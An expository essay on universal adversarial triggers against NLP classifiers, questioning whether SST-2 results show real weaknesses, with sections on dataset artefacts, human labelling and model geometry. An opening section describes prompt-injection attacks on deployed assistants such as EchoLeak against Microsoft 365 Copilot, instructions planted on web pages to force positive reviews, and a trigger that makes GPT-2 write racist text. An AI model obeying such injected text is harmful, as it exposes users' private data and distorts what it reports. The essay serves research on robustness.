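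A classifier's decision rule should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is worse than letting one spam message through, and that designers of spam filters take this into account. A cautious filter might block an email only when the probability of spam is at least 90%, so a spammer only needs to get it below that threshold. On SST-2, both kinds of error count equally and the classifier picks the more probable label, so a trigger has to push the probability of the wrong label past 50%.

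The average success rate can be the wrong measure for an agent with access to private data. The software developer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of prompt injections is almost useless, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to steal the data only once. The same filter would score very well on accuracy under attack.

### How people attack deployed systems

In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. The attack relied on the assistant treating an outsider's text as instructions while it had access to private information. The title of a paper cited in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. *Skill-Inject* (2026) reports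 that Microsoft Copilot and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot remain vulnerable to carefully written injections.

Researchers discovered EchoLeak, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of ordinary use from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines. The search found 15,387 confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems. Many were defensive, such as demands not to reuse a page's content, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. But 502 tried to force a positive review, so some people do want to manipulate what a model concludes about a product or a page. Of all the instructions, 99% told the model in plain language to drop its task and do something else. The classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked cannot follow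 instructions, so this method could not be tried on them.

These attacks are weak so far. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance was at most 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

Khodayari and colleagues found their cases by searching for nearly 4,000 known phrases, which a string of unrelated words would not have matched, so the 99% does not rule out the use of optimised strings. Google also began with familiar phrases in a similar search, which it reported in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, with little sign that attackers had adopted published research at scale, although malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google attributes the earlier lack of interest to the difficulty of the attacks and to the systems often being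 unable to carry out harmful actions reliably.

The balance may be changing. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. By August, criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### The ready-made attack

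A defender of SST-2 can reply that universal triggers model one real threat, in which one skilled person prepares an attack that anyone can copy. This partly answers the objection that real attackers lack the access and skill to run a gradient search.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, partly supports the reply in a dissent printed in their paper. The main text suggests that a model that makes errors on more of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow argues that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A universal trigger is repeatable by design. Its average success rate also matters to someone who sends a million emails and needs only a few to arrive.

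People certainly copy attacks from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they collected. That figure overstates how far attacks spread from person to person, because four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host that repeated the text across hundreds of pages. Two others appeared on 373 and 1,018 hosts, which looks much more like copying.

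That reply is limited, because a copied string is useful only if it works on a model that its inventor may never have seen. Success on the inventor's own SST-2 classifier is no evidence that it will. Publication also helps defenders, since a filter can block a published string, and Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves second has a considerable advantage. The attacker can then search for another string, so the threat depends on how quickly new triggers appear and how long each one keeps working.

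The threat of copying is a reason to study universal strings, but not to study them on film reviews. Researchers could run the same search on spam or abusive messages, require the harmful content to stay intact, and count how many messages get through. Chen and colleagues mention universal triggers in their review of earlier attacks but do not include them in the Advbench experiments.

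## Does the trigger leave the correct label unchanged?

The words a trigger adds may change how a reader would judge the text, in which case the classifier's new prediction may be right. Both defenders and critics of SST-2 usually assume that a prediction flipped by a trigger is wrong. A trigger is more likely to change the correct label in sentiment analysis than in many other tasks. Adding "awful" to the front of a film review gives evidence about its sentiment, while adding three stray words to the front of a football report doesn't turn it into a science report.

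Arockiaraj and colleagues put the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a sentence calling a film "as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". Some readers would call the result positive because the praise is longer, while others might take the opening as the verdict and the praise as sarcasm. The crowd workers who rated the Stanford Sentiment Treebank could have left their slider near the middle for such a text. SST-2 leaves out sentences rated neutral, so a review with a trigger may have no correct label there, yet researchers still score it against the original label.

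### Gaps in the ban on sentiment words

Wallace and colleagues tried to keep triggers from changing the correct label by removing every word in a published sentiment lexicon from the search vocabulary. The ban worked well for "zoning tapping fiennes". "Zoning" and "tapping" have no bearing on a film's quality, and "Fiennes" is a film actor's surname, so the trigger probably wouldn't change a reader's mind about a review.

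The ban does not always work as well. When Song and colleagues reran the original search with the same lexicon, the three-word trigger for negative reviews was "vividly riveting soar", and "riveting" is standard praise for a film. The eight-word version began "sunny vitality blessed lifetime".

A search that ranks nearly the whole vocabulary by its effect on the classifier will tend to find whatever sentiment words the list omits. A list of single words also can't exclude words that express sentiment only in combination. The eight-word trigger, for example, ends in "without pitfalls", which is favourable although neither word is praise. Song and colleagues' own trigger, "combined energy efficiency", is a cleaner result because it doesn't express an opinion about a film.

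### Triggers that criticise the film

Arockiaraj and colleagues report no ban on sentiment words. Their aim was to make triggers read like sensible English, and they added two controls to the original search. The search proposes 100 candidates for each position, and a part-of-speech filter keeps only those that fit a common three-word pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search with a beam of five then ranks the partial triggers by

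$$\text{score} = \mathcal{L} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, so a high value means a strong attack. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under GPT-2. The 5 raises every score equally, so it can't affect the ranking. A perplexity of 20,000 lowers a trigger's score by one point, but an increase from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.045. With this weight, the perplexity term removes extreme gibberish but barely separates a fluent phrase from a clumsy one.

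Neither control accounts for the words' meaning. The adverb-adjective-noun pattern is also a natural way to give a verdict on a film, and the method found the triggers "uselessly idiotic teleprompter" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. Accuracy fell to as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also ran simpler attacks for comparison, which help explain these figures. The table shows accuracy on the development set with three words added to the front of each review.

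| How they chose the words | Positive reviews | Accuracy | Negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% | | 89.3% |
| By hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% | "positive", repeated | 47.2% |
| Frequent words in the other class | bad, much, characters | 38.1% | good, funny, comedy | 44.2% |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20.3% |
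| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9.3% |

On positive reviews, the gradient search lowered accuracy by 82 points, the random search by 80, and the simple phrase "bad bad bad" by 53. Most of the drop therefore doesn't require a clever attack. It shows how much weight the classifier gives to plain criticism at the start of a text, and a good sentiment classifier should take such criticism into account.

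The classifier may still give the trigger words too much weight. Perhaps nearly every reader would still call the altered reviews positive, in which case the flipped predictions are errors. Accuracy figures can't show whether readers would agree, because they are calculated as if the original labels were still correct, and Arockiaraj and colleagues report no human labels for the altered reviews.

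In their error analysis, Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "Irredeemably disgusting garbage" failed to flip the classifier's prediction for some reviews that open with criticism and then turn to praise, such as one that says a film is corny and predictable "but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". They suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what follows a "but" or a "still". If so, it treats the trigger as one more complaint before the praise, much as a person might.

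They describe their results as directly comparable with those of Wallace and colleagues because both use the same data and split. The comparison is misleading, since one search could use "worthless" and "disgusting" and the other could not. "Zoning tapping fiennes" left 29.1% of positive reviews correctly classified, compared with 37.8% for "bad bad bad". The two figures come from different classifiers and different sets of reviews, so the gap may not be meaningful. But three irrelevant words did about as much damage as three negative ones, which is much better evidence of a fault than the 4% is.

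### The same problem in fact-checking

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured how much a trigger's strength depends on changing the claim's meaning. They attacked a RoBERTa model that classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. Each trigger was a single word placed before the claim.

Of the 18 strongest triggers that the ordinary search found across the six possible label changes, 8 were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Adding a negation can make a supported claim false, in which case the model is right to switch its label from "supports" to "refutes". On supported claims, the ten best triggers for this switch cut the model's F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines two kinds of error, from 0.938 to an average of 0.060.

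Atanasova and colleagues then added a second model, trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The new search looked for the word $w$ that minimises

$$(e_w - e)^{\top} \nabla_e \mathcal{L} + (o_w - o)^{\top} \nabla_o \mathcal{L}'$$

The first term is the usual estimate of how much the word would push the fact-checking model toward the target label. In the second, $o$ and $o_w$ are the embeddings of the current word and its replacement in the similarity model, and $\mathcal{L}'$ is small when that model gives its highest similarity rating to the claims with and without the trigger. A word like "nothing" scores well on the first term but badly on the second.

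With the extra condition, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation. Average F1 on supported claims rose from 0.060 to 0.702, so the attack lost about three quarters of its effect. The drop from 0.938 without a trigger was still substantial, and results varied widely between triggers, so some stayed effective. The attack weakened most in the switch from "supports" to "refutes", where negation helps most. For the switch from "refutes" to "supports", F1 rose only from 0.749 to 0.778.

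The similarity model can make mistakes. Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write whole claims containing the trigger words, and used another model to discard any that seemed to have the wrong label. People then labelled 312 of the remaining claims, and the intended labels scored an F1 of only 0.589 against theirs. The automatic check had approved all of these claims, so it is a poor substitute for having people check the labels.

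### How attacks fare under stricter rules

Most research on this question is about attacks that replace words in a text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe four constraints that an attacker may have to meet, depending on the purpose of the attack:

- Semantics: the new text means the same as the old one. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" breaks this rule.
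- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors.
- Overlap: the two texts remain similar character by character.
- Non-suspicion: a reader would not suspect that someone had altered the text.

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that are supposed to replace words with synonyms. They asked people to rate whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one of the worse examples, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the new text.

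The wording of the question matters in such surveys. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. The new version required the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the originals, and it ran a grammar checker on every change. Its success rate against BERT fell from more than 80% to less than 20% on all five data sets they tried. On one of these, the collection of Rotten Tomatoes excerpts from which SST-2 comes, the average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

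The other 76 points may include some valid attacks. A change can alter the meaning without altering the sentiment, as when a romantic ride becomes a romantic journey by train. The similarity thresholds may also exclude harmless substitutions along with harmful ones. When Morris and colleagues removed only the rule about similar words, the attack's success rate on the Rotten Tomatoes data rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%, so the grammar checker did little to limit the attack.

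TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that its search was better. When they compared the two attacks under identical rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules, and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones), though it ran the classifier far more often. TextFooler had looked stronger because its rules were looser. Similarly, if a trigger search without the sentiment-word ban reports a lower accuracy, the looser rules may be the reason, rather than a better search.

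### AdvGLUE and the 90% figure

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to limit their test set, AdvGLUE, to valid attacks. It covers five GLUE tasks and draws on 14 sources of difficult examples, including automatic attacks and sentences written by people. The SST-2 part has 1,420 test examples.

For SST-2, they ran eight automatic attacks that needed filtering. Five change individual words, and three rewrite the sentence. Each attack was aimed at one of three targets: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A successful word-level example then had to pass four checks:

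1. It also fools the two targets for which the attacker did not design it.
2. It changes no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five trained crowd workers agree on its label.
4. Their label matches the original one.

The eight attacks had an average success rate on SST-2 of 63.48% before these checks and 6.47% after. Rates varied widely between attacks, with one succeeding on 97.7% of sentences and another on 0.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either change the meaning or also mislead human annotators.

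Their own breakdown doesn't support that statement. The next table shows what happened to successful examples from the five word-level attacks on SST-2. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the examples annotators saw that they rejected.

| Attack | Failed to fool other models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose the other label | Kept | Rejected when people looked |
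|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 65% |
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 63% |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 22% |
| CompAttack | 53.6% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 3.2% | 13.4% | 50% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 52% |
| Average | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |

Programs removed about 78% of the examples before anyone read them. Most of these had failed to fool a second or third model, which is unrelated to whether the label was still correct. If an example fools only BERT, BERT has still made an error. People rejected 12% of all the successful examples, but they agreed that the label had changed in only a third of those cases.

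Between 12% and 90% of the examples could be invalid, depending on how many of the unread ones are. Annotators rejected about half of the examples they read, but the filters had made that group unrepresentative. A review whose sentiment has changed should flip the prediction of every good classifier, so the transfer check tends to keep invalid examples and discard those that exploit a quirk of one model. The limit on changed words probably favors valid examples instead.

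The rule that four of five annotators must agree is also strict. After training, the SST-2 annotators individually gave the right label to 89.2% of ordinary sentences. If their mistakes were independent, this rule would reject about 9% of unaltered sentences.

The differences between attacks are more reliable than the overall figure. Annotators rejected 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which introduces small misspellings that people can easily read. They rejected more than 60% of those from SememePSO and TextFooler, which replace whole words.

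None of the 14 sources is a universal trigger. The closest in form adds random web links and user names to a text and contributes 320 of the 1,420 SST-2 examples. Wang and colleagues treated these examples as valid by definition and did not ask annotators to check them. That is reasonable for a meaningless link, but it would not be for words that a search has chosen because they push a sentiment classifier toward "negative".

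### What readers made of altered reviews

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured the effect on labels more directly, with a larger survey. They recruited 378 adults to judge film and business reviews, some altered by one of nine word-based attacks. Each person first labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, each from a different review.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The alterations therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% disagreement that Dyrmishi and colleagues stress.

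Results again differed widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. For TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from unaltered text. Morris and colleagues' judges had been unsure whether TextFooler preserved the meaning of a review, but it evidently preserves sentiment more often than exact meaning. This is another reason not to treat the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% as a measure of changed labels.

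BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take replacement words from a masked language model, and all three changed the correct label significantly more often than people mislabelled ordinary text. A fluent replacement can easily reverse the sentiment, because "dull film" reads as naturally as "gripping film". The perplexity term that Arockiaraj and colleagues used has the same weakness.

Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the others. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words, but the share of correct labels did not depend on that number. A study that measures only how natural a text looks therefore can't show whether the text keeps its label. Song and colleagues, for example, asked crowd workers whether a review with a trigger looked natural, but not whether it was positive or negative.

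### From replaced words to added ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that people may perceive inserted words differently from replaced ones. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" removes the evidence that made the review positive, while a trigger leaves the whole review in place. If the added words are irrelevant, readers should keep the original label more often than they do after a substitution, so the rejection rates for TextFooler or BAE can't serve as estimates for "zoning tapping fiennes".

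Changing the correct label is also a more serious problem for a universal trigger than for a substitution attack. A substitution attack changes each review differently, so some of its examples may be valid even if others are not. A universal trigger puts the same words in front of every review, so if those words amount to an opinion of the film, they cast doubt on the entire result.

A fluent trigger can add to the problem. Readers will probably dismiss "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise, but they may take "irredeemably disgusting garbage" as the reviewer's opinion. A trigger can also change the meaning of the words that follow it. Song and colleagues' trigger "but neither the" contains no sentiment word, but "neither" could lead a reader to expect the praise that follows to be denied.

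A trigger search can select any effective words its rules allow, even if they change the correct label. Negations worked against the fact-checking model, and words of criticism worked against the sentiment classifier. Neither search distinguished between causing a model error and changing what the text meant.

### How to check a trigger

The most important step is to have people label reviews with the trigger attached. Researchers could draw a random sample from the class that the trigger is meant to flip and show each review with the trigger to one group and without it to another. The second group is necessary because people also disagree about ordinary reviews. The answer options should include "mixed or unclear", since a forced choice would hide reviews that have no correct label. At the rates that Wang and colleagues paid for AdvGLUE, 1,000 judgements would cost less than $100.

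The success rate should then cover only reviews that readers still place in the original class:

$$\text{valid success rate} = \frac{\text{flipped by the trigger, label unchanged for readers}}{\text{correct beforehand, label unchanged for readers}}$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 positive reviews, and adding a trigger flips its prediction on 60 of them, for an ordinary success rate of 67%. With the trigger added, readers no longer call 30 of the 90 reviews positive, and the classifier's prediction flipped on 28 of those 30. Excluding the 30 leaves 60 reviews, 32 of them with flipped predictions, for a valid success rate of 53%.

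Researchers should also test the trigger on its own, for example by asking people to rate it on the treebank's scale, where 0.4 to 0.6 counts as neutral. A trigger that people rate outside this range carries sentiment, whether or not its words appear in a lexicon. It is also useful to run the classifier on the trigger alone. If people rate the phrase neutral but the classifier labels it negative with high confidence, the classifier has made a clear error even without a review. However, a neutral rating doesn't show that a trigger leaves the correct label unchanged, because people might rate "but neither the" as neutral even though it affects how they read the next words.

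Wallace and colleagues ran similar controls on other tasks. When they gave GPT-2 only the last word of the trigger that made it write racist text, 2% of 100 samples were explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the full trigger. For question answering, they added the target answer without the surrounding trigger words, and the attack succeeded substantially less often. These tests ruled out the most obvious explanation for each attack, that the last word or the target answer was enough by itself.

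The most obvious explanation for a sentiment trigger's effect is that it contains criticism or praise, so the natural baseline is a plain word such as "bad", repeated to the length of the trigger and tested on the same classifier. A string of neutral words, such as "the the the", would show how much accuracy falls merely because the input begins with odd text. If people rate a trigger as neutral and it lowers accuracy more than "bad bad bad" does, it exposes a real fault in the classifier. If the trigger contains criticism and lowers accuracy only slightly more than "bad bad bad", the search has found little that a person couldn't have written by hand.

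## Is the weakness in the model or in the data?

Even a trigger that leaves the correct label unchanged may reveal little about how robust other models are. Suppose "fiennes" pushes a classifier toward "negative" only because the reviewers in SST-2 disliked a few films with an actor of that name. Researchers call such an accidental link between words and labels a data-set artefact. A spam filter trained on emails would not have learned that link, so the trigger's success on film reviews would predict little about the filter. If the trigger instead exploits how a common type of network processes text, other models of that type should share the weakness even if they were trained on different material.

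### A single word on SNLI

The best evidence for artefacts comes from SNLI, whose sentence pairs each have a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise is "a man plays a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "a man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "a man is asleep" contradicts it (contradiction), and "a famous man plays a guitar" may or may not be true (neutral).

Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of every hypothesis and left the premises unchanged. They searched for words using the averaged gradients of two models, then also tested them on a third model they had left out of the search. The word "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15% on the first two models, and from 91% to 0.5% on the third. One model labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions.

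"Nobody" is a negation, so adding it may change the correct label, as negations did in the fact-checking experiment. "Championship" is not a negation, yet when it was added, all three models classified less than 1% of entailment pairs correctly. It may also change the correct label, though, because the model mostly switched to "neutral", and a reader might agree that a premise about a guitarist doesn't support a hypothesis that mentions a championship.

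Finding a word that breaks entailment predictions takes little searching. When Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found "zombie" by random sampling, and it reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.2%. The hand-picked word "spaghetti" reduced it to 20%, but raised accuracy on contradiction pairs from 80% to 90%. Their model seems to stop predicting entailment when almost any unexpected word appears, which helps when entailment would have been the wrong answer.

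### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Wallace and colleagues tested for artefacts with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of hypotheses that contain the word $w$ and have the label $c$, $p(w)$ is the share that contain $w$, and $p(c)$ is the share with label $c$.

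Suppose a data set has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and a word appears in 300 of them, 280 of them labeled contradiction. Then $p(w, c)$ is 0.0093. If the word had nothing to do with the label, $p(w, c)$ would be $0.01 \times 0.333 = 0.0033$. The ratio is 2.8, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 1.03. A word that appears equally often with each label has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0.

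PMI overrates rare words. A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3, so its PMI is higher than that of the word with 280 contradictions, even though one appearance is almost no evidence. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The common word's counts become 380, 110 and 110, and its PMI falls to 0.64. The rare word's counts become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls below 0.01.

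They then ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses by their PMI with each label, and looked up ten trigger words for each target.

| Label the trigger should produce | Trigger words above the 95th percentile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | nobody, sleeps, cats, aliens |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | winning, vacation, favorite, joyously |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | least, near, device, objects |

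"Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction, which makes sense given how crowd workers wrote the data. They saw a photo caption and had to invent a hypothesis for each label, and an easy way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that nobody is there or that the people are asleep.

A gradient search might favour such words for some other reason, so Wallace and colleagues also tested words with the highest PMI for contradiction, taken straight from the data without a search. On one model, "no", "tv" and "naked" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker with the training data but no access to the model could have found these triggers by counting words.

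This is good evidence that the SNLI models rely on artefacts, but it doesn't show that artefacts explain the whole effect. If "spaghetti" also breaks most entailment predictions, a word may not need a high PMI to act as a trigger. A useful control would be to test many words with average PMI.

### Why contradictions resist

Triggers lowered accuracy far less on contradiction pairs. The five most effective words lowered it by 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 90 points on entailment pairs and 64 to 81 on neutral ones.

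Wallace and colleagues suspect that the reason is another artefact. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise, a bias that McCoy and colleagues described in 2019. An attacker can't exploit this bias with a universal trigger, because the trigger is the same for every pair and can't repeat the words of a particular premise.

The detailed predictions fit this explanation. Before the attack, one model mislabelled 5.1% of contradiction pairs as entailment. With any of the five best triggers added in front, it mislabelled at most 2.9% this way, so all the added errors were pairs labelled "neutral". Words such as "least" and "near" have a very high PMI with entailment but don't make the model predict it, so a strong association is not always enough to make a trigger.

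The overlap explanation remains a conjecture. An attack that copied words from each premise into its hypothesis would test the explanation, but it would no longer be universal. A simpler possibility is that adding a word rarely turns a false hypothesis into one that the premise supports, so a model that keeps predicting contradiction may be right.

### Where word counts fall short

Mutual information explains much less on SQuAD, where the model has to pick an answer out of a paragraph. The attacker puts a string containing a planted answer in front of the paragraph, such as "january 2014" for every question that begins with "when". Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to appear within four words of a correct answer to each type of question. "Because" ranked highest before answers to "why" questions, and their trigger included it. But the trigger also contained "why" and "how",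 which never appear in that position in the data.

For each question type, they also built twenty triggers by placing words with high PMI around the planted answer, and kept the best one. The table shows how often the BiDAF model gave exactly the planted answer. The last two columns use the words the gradient search found, first in random order and then in their original order.

| Question | Planted answer alone | Best trigger from high-PMI words | Search words, shuffled (average) | Search words, in order |
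|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.2% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 34.8% | 42.9% |

High-PMI words help somewhat for "who" questions but add almost nothing for other question types. Word order also matters, especially for "why" questions, and PMI doesn't account for the order of the words around the answer.

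Another test suggests how the model chooses an answer. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF apparently picks a phrase of the right type, and the rest of the question makes the triggers somewhat less effective because it ties the answer to a particular part of the paragraph. This shortcut may also come from the training data, if type alone is usually enough to find the answer, but counting individual words would not reveal it.

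### Three kinds of network on SST-2

Li and colleagues asked the same question about SST-2 and compared three small networks: an LSTM, a convolutional network and a self-attention network. The convolutional network scans a text for runs of two to five words. In the self-attention network, the representation of each word depends on every other word in the text. They trained each type of network with embeddings learned from SST-2 alone, and with three kinds of ready-made embeddings that stayed fixed during training. The table shows how often triggers from the original search made the networks classify positive reviews as negative.

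| Embeddings | LSTM | Convolutional | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from SST-2 | 53% | 100% | 43% |
| GloVe | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| FastText | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | 43% | 25% | 16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTM and the convolutional network are vulnerable because they rely on artefacts, and that self-attention gives some protection against them. Their best example of an artefact is "Lawrence", a trigger word for the convolutional network. It appears 12 times in the training data, 11 of them with the label that the trigger should produce. The link is accidental, since a surname has no bearing on the quality of a film.

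A small data set is bound to contain such links. If a word appears in 12 reviews, each equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 11 of them will share a label in about 0.6% of cases. Among 1,000 neutral words of that frequency, about six would look as one-sided as "Lawrence" by chance, and a trigger search is good at finding them.

The self-attention network's triggers were different. One was "mess", although only 1 of the word's 30 appearances was in an example with the target label. If the network had relied on that association, the word would have pushed its predictions away from that label.

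Li and colleagues also used the five words with the highest PMI as triggers, one at a time. These triggers succeeded on 10% to 20% of reviews with the LSTM, 10% to 50% with the convolutional network, and 0% with the self-attention model. The rates count every review that ends up with the target label, which may include some that the model would have mislabelled without a trigger. Even with those included, most of the rates are well below those from the gradient search, so single-word associations explain only part of the weakness on SST-2.

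This test may also understate the association, because Li and colleagues give a formula for PMI without the added counts. Under that formula, a word that occurs 11 times, always with the target label, scores no higher than a word that occurs once with that label. That is probably why "appears", which had the target label in all 11 of its occurrences, ranked only 3,664th of 17,356 words. The top five may be words that the model saw only a few times and learned little about.

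The case for self-attention is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On SST-2 without pretrained embeddings, its advantage over the LSTM was only ten points, though it was larger on Yelp reviews (15% against 55%). With GloVe or FastText, the advantage disappeared. The reviews, labels and network design were the same with and without these embeddings, so the extra weakness must come from the embeddings or from how the network uses them. GloVe and FastText are trained on large collections of general text, so a weakness in them could affect models for many other tasks.

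### Retraining as a test

Another way to separate the two explanations is to train a model further on some of the examples it fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed this in 2019 and called it inoculation. If a little extra training fixes the failures without lowering ordinary accuracy, the original data probably lacked such examples. If the failures persist, the model itself may be unable to handle them. In their experiments, extra training fixed failures on examples with negation but did little for examples with misspelled words.

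Arockiaraj and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2026 and concluded that the vulnerability on SST-2 was "a dataset problem rather than a model problem". After they retrained their classifier on reviews with triggers attached, its accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3% to 49%, and its accuracy on reviews without triggers did not fall.

The result supports a weaker conclusion, because better data had not solved the problem. The classifier still failed on half of the attacked reviews after 100 rounds of attack and retraining. Inoculation also can't show whether a data set is misleading or merely incomplete. Ordinary reviews don't contain sentences that open with "zoning tapping fiennes", and a model might mishandle such input even if its training data contained no accidental links.

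### A geometric explanation

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in the model's internal representations. They first confirmed that triggers work on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

| Reviews | No trigger | Five-word trigger | Ten-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
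| Positive | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Negative | 92.4% | 10.0% | 1.6% |

DistilBERT is built from self-attention layers, so these figures are further evidence that self-attention alone does not reliably protect a model. Subhash and colleagues also tested a simple explanation, that DistilBERT's attention to the trigger words was unusually high, but found no conclusive sign of it.

A model represents a text numerically, as a point in a space where texts of similar meaning are close together. Subhash and colleagues conjecture that a trigger search finds a string whose point lies among those of the texts the attacker wants the model to produce. If they are right, the model represents the string much as it would a meaningful sentence, even though the string looks like gibberish to a person.

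They tested the idea on GPT-2 with the trigger that makes it write racist text. They compared variants of the trigger with nine other groups of sentences, including the racist sentences used to find it, other racist sentences, and harmless ones about the same ethnic groups or about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged GPT-2's final representations of the tokens, which gave 768 numbers, and reduced these with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The trigger was closest to the two racist groups whether they reduced the data to 3 or 250 dimensions, and with all four distance measures they used.

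Two other triggers gave less clear results. A trigger meant to produce claims that the earth is flat was close both to such claims and to sentences arguing against them. An anti-vaccination trigger was likewise close to sentences in favour of vaccines. These triggers seem to capture a topic rather than an opinion, which would be a serious limitation for sentiment analysis, where praise and criticism of a film share a topic and differ only in opinion.

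Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture, and they left sentiment classifiers for future work. An SST-2 classifier that labels a text "negative" must already represent it on the negative side of its final boundary, so finding "zoning tapping fiennes" there would explain nothing. Finding the trigger near hostile reviews in a model not trained on sentiment would be more informative. If the conjecture is right, the weakness lies mainly in how language models represent strange strings, and a cleaner data set would not remove it.

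### Short reviews and overlapping phrases

SST-2 makes accidental links more likely, partly because its texts are short. According to *SentiWords* (2015), sentences in the full treebank average 20.4 words, of which only about 11 are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. A trigger of three such words would supply about a fifth of the content words in the combined text. Two older sentiment dictionaries contained none of the words in about 40% of the sentences. Those dictionaries are small, but the figure suggests that a classifier often has to judge a review by words that are not obviously praise or criticism, so it might come to rely on a surname.

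The training examples also overlap, because the labels cover every node of every parse tree, down to single words, as *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) describes. The GLUE version has nearly ten training examples for each training sentence. If one hostile review mentions an actor, the name may appear in several nested phrases from that review, so a single coincidence looks like a pattern.

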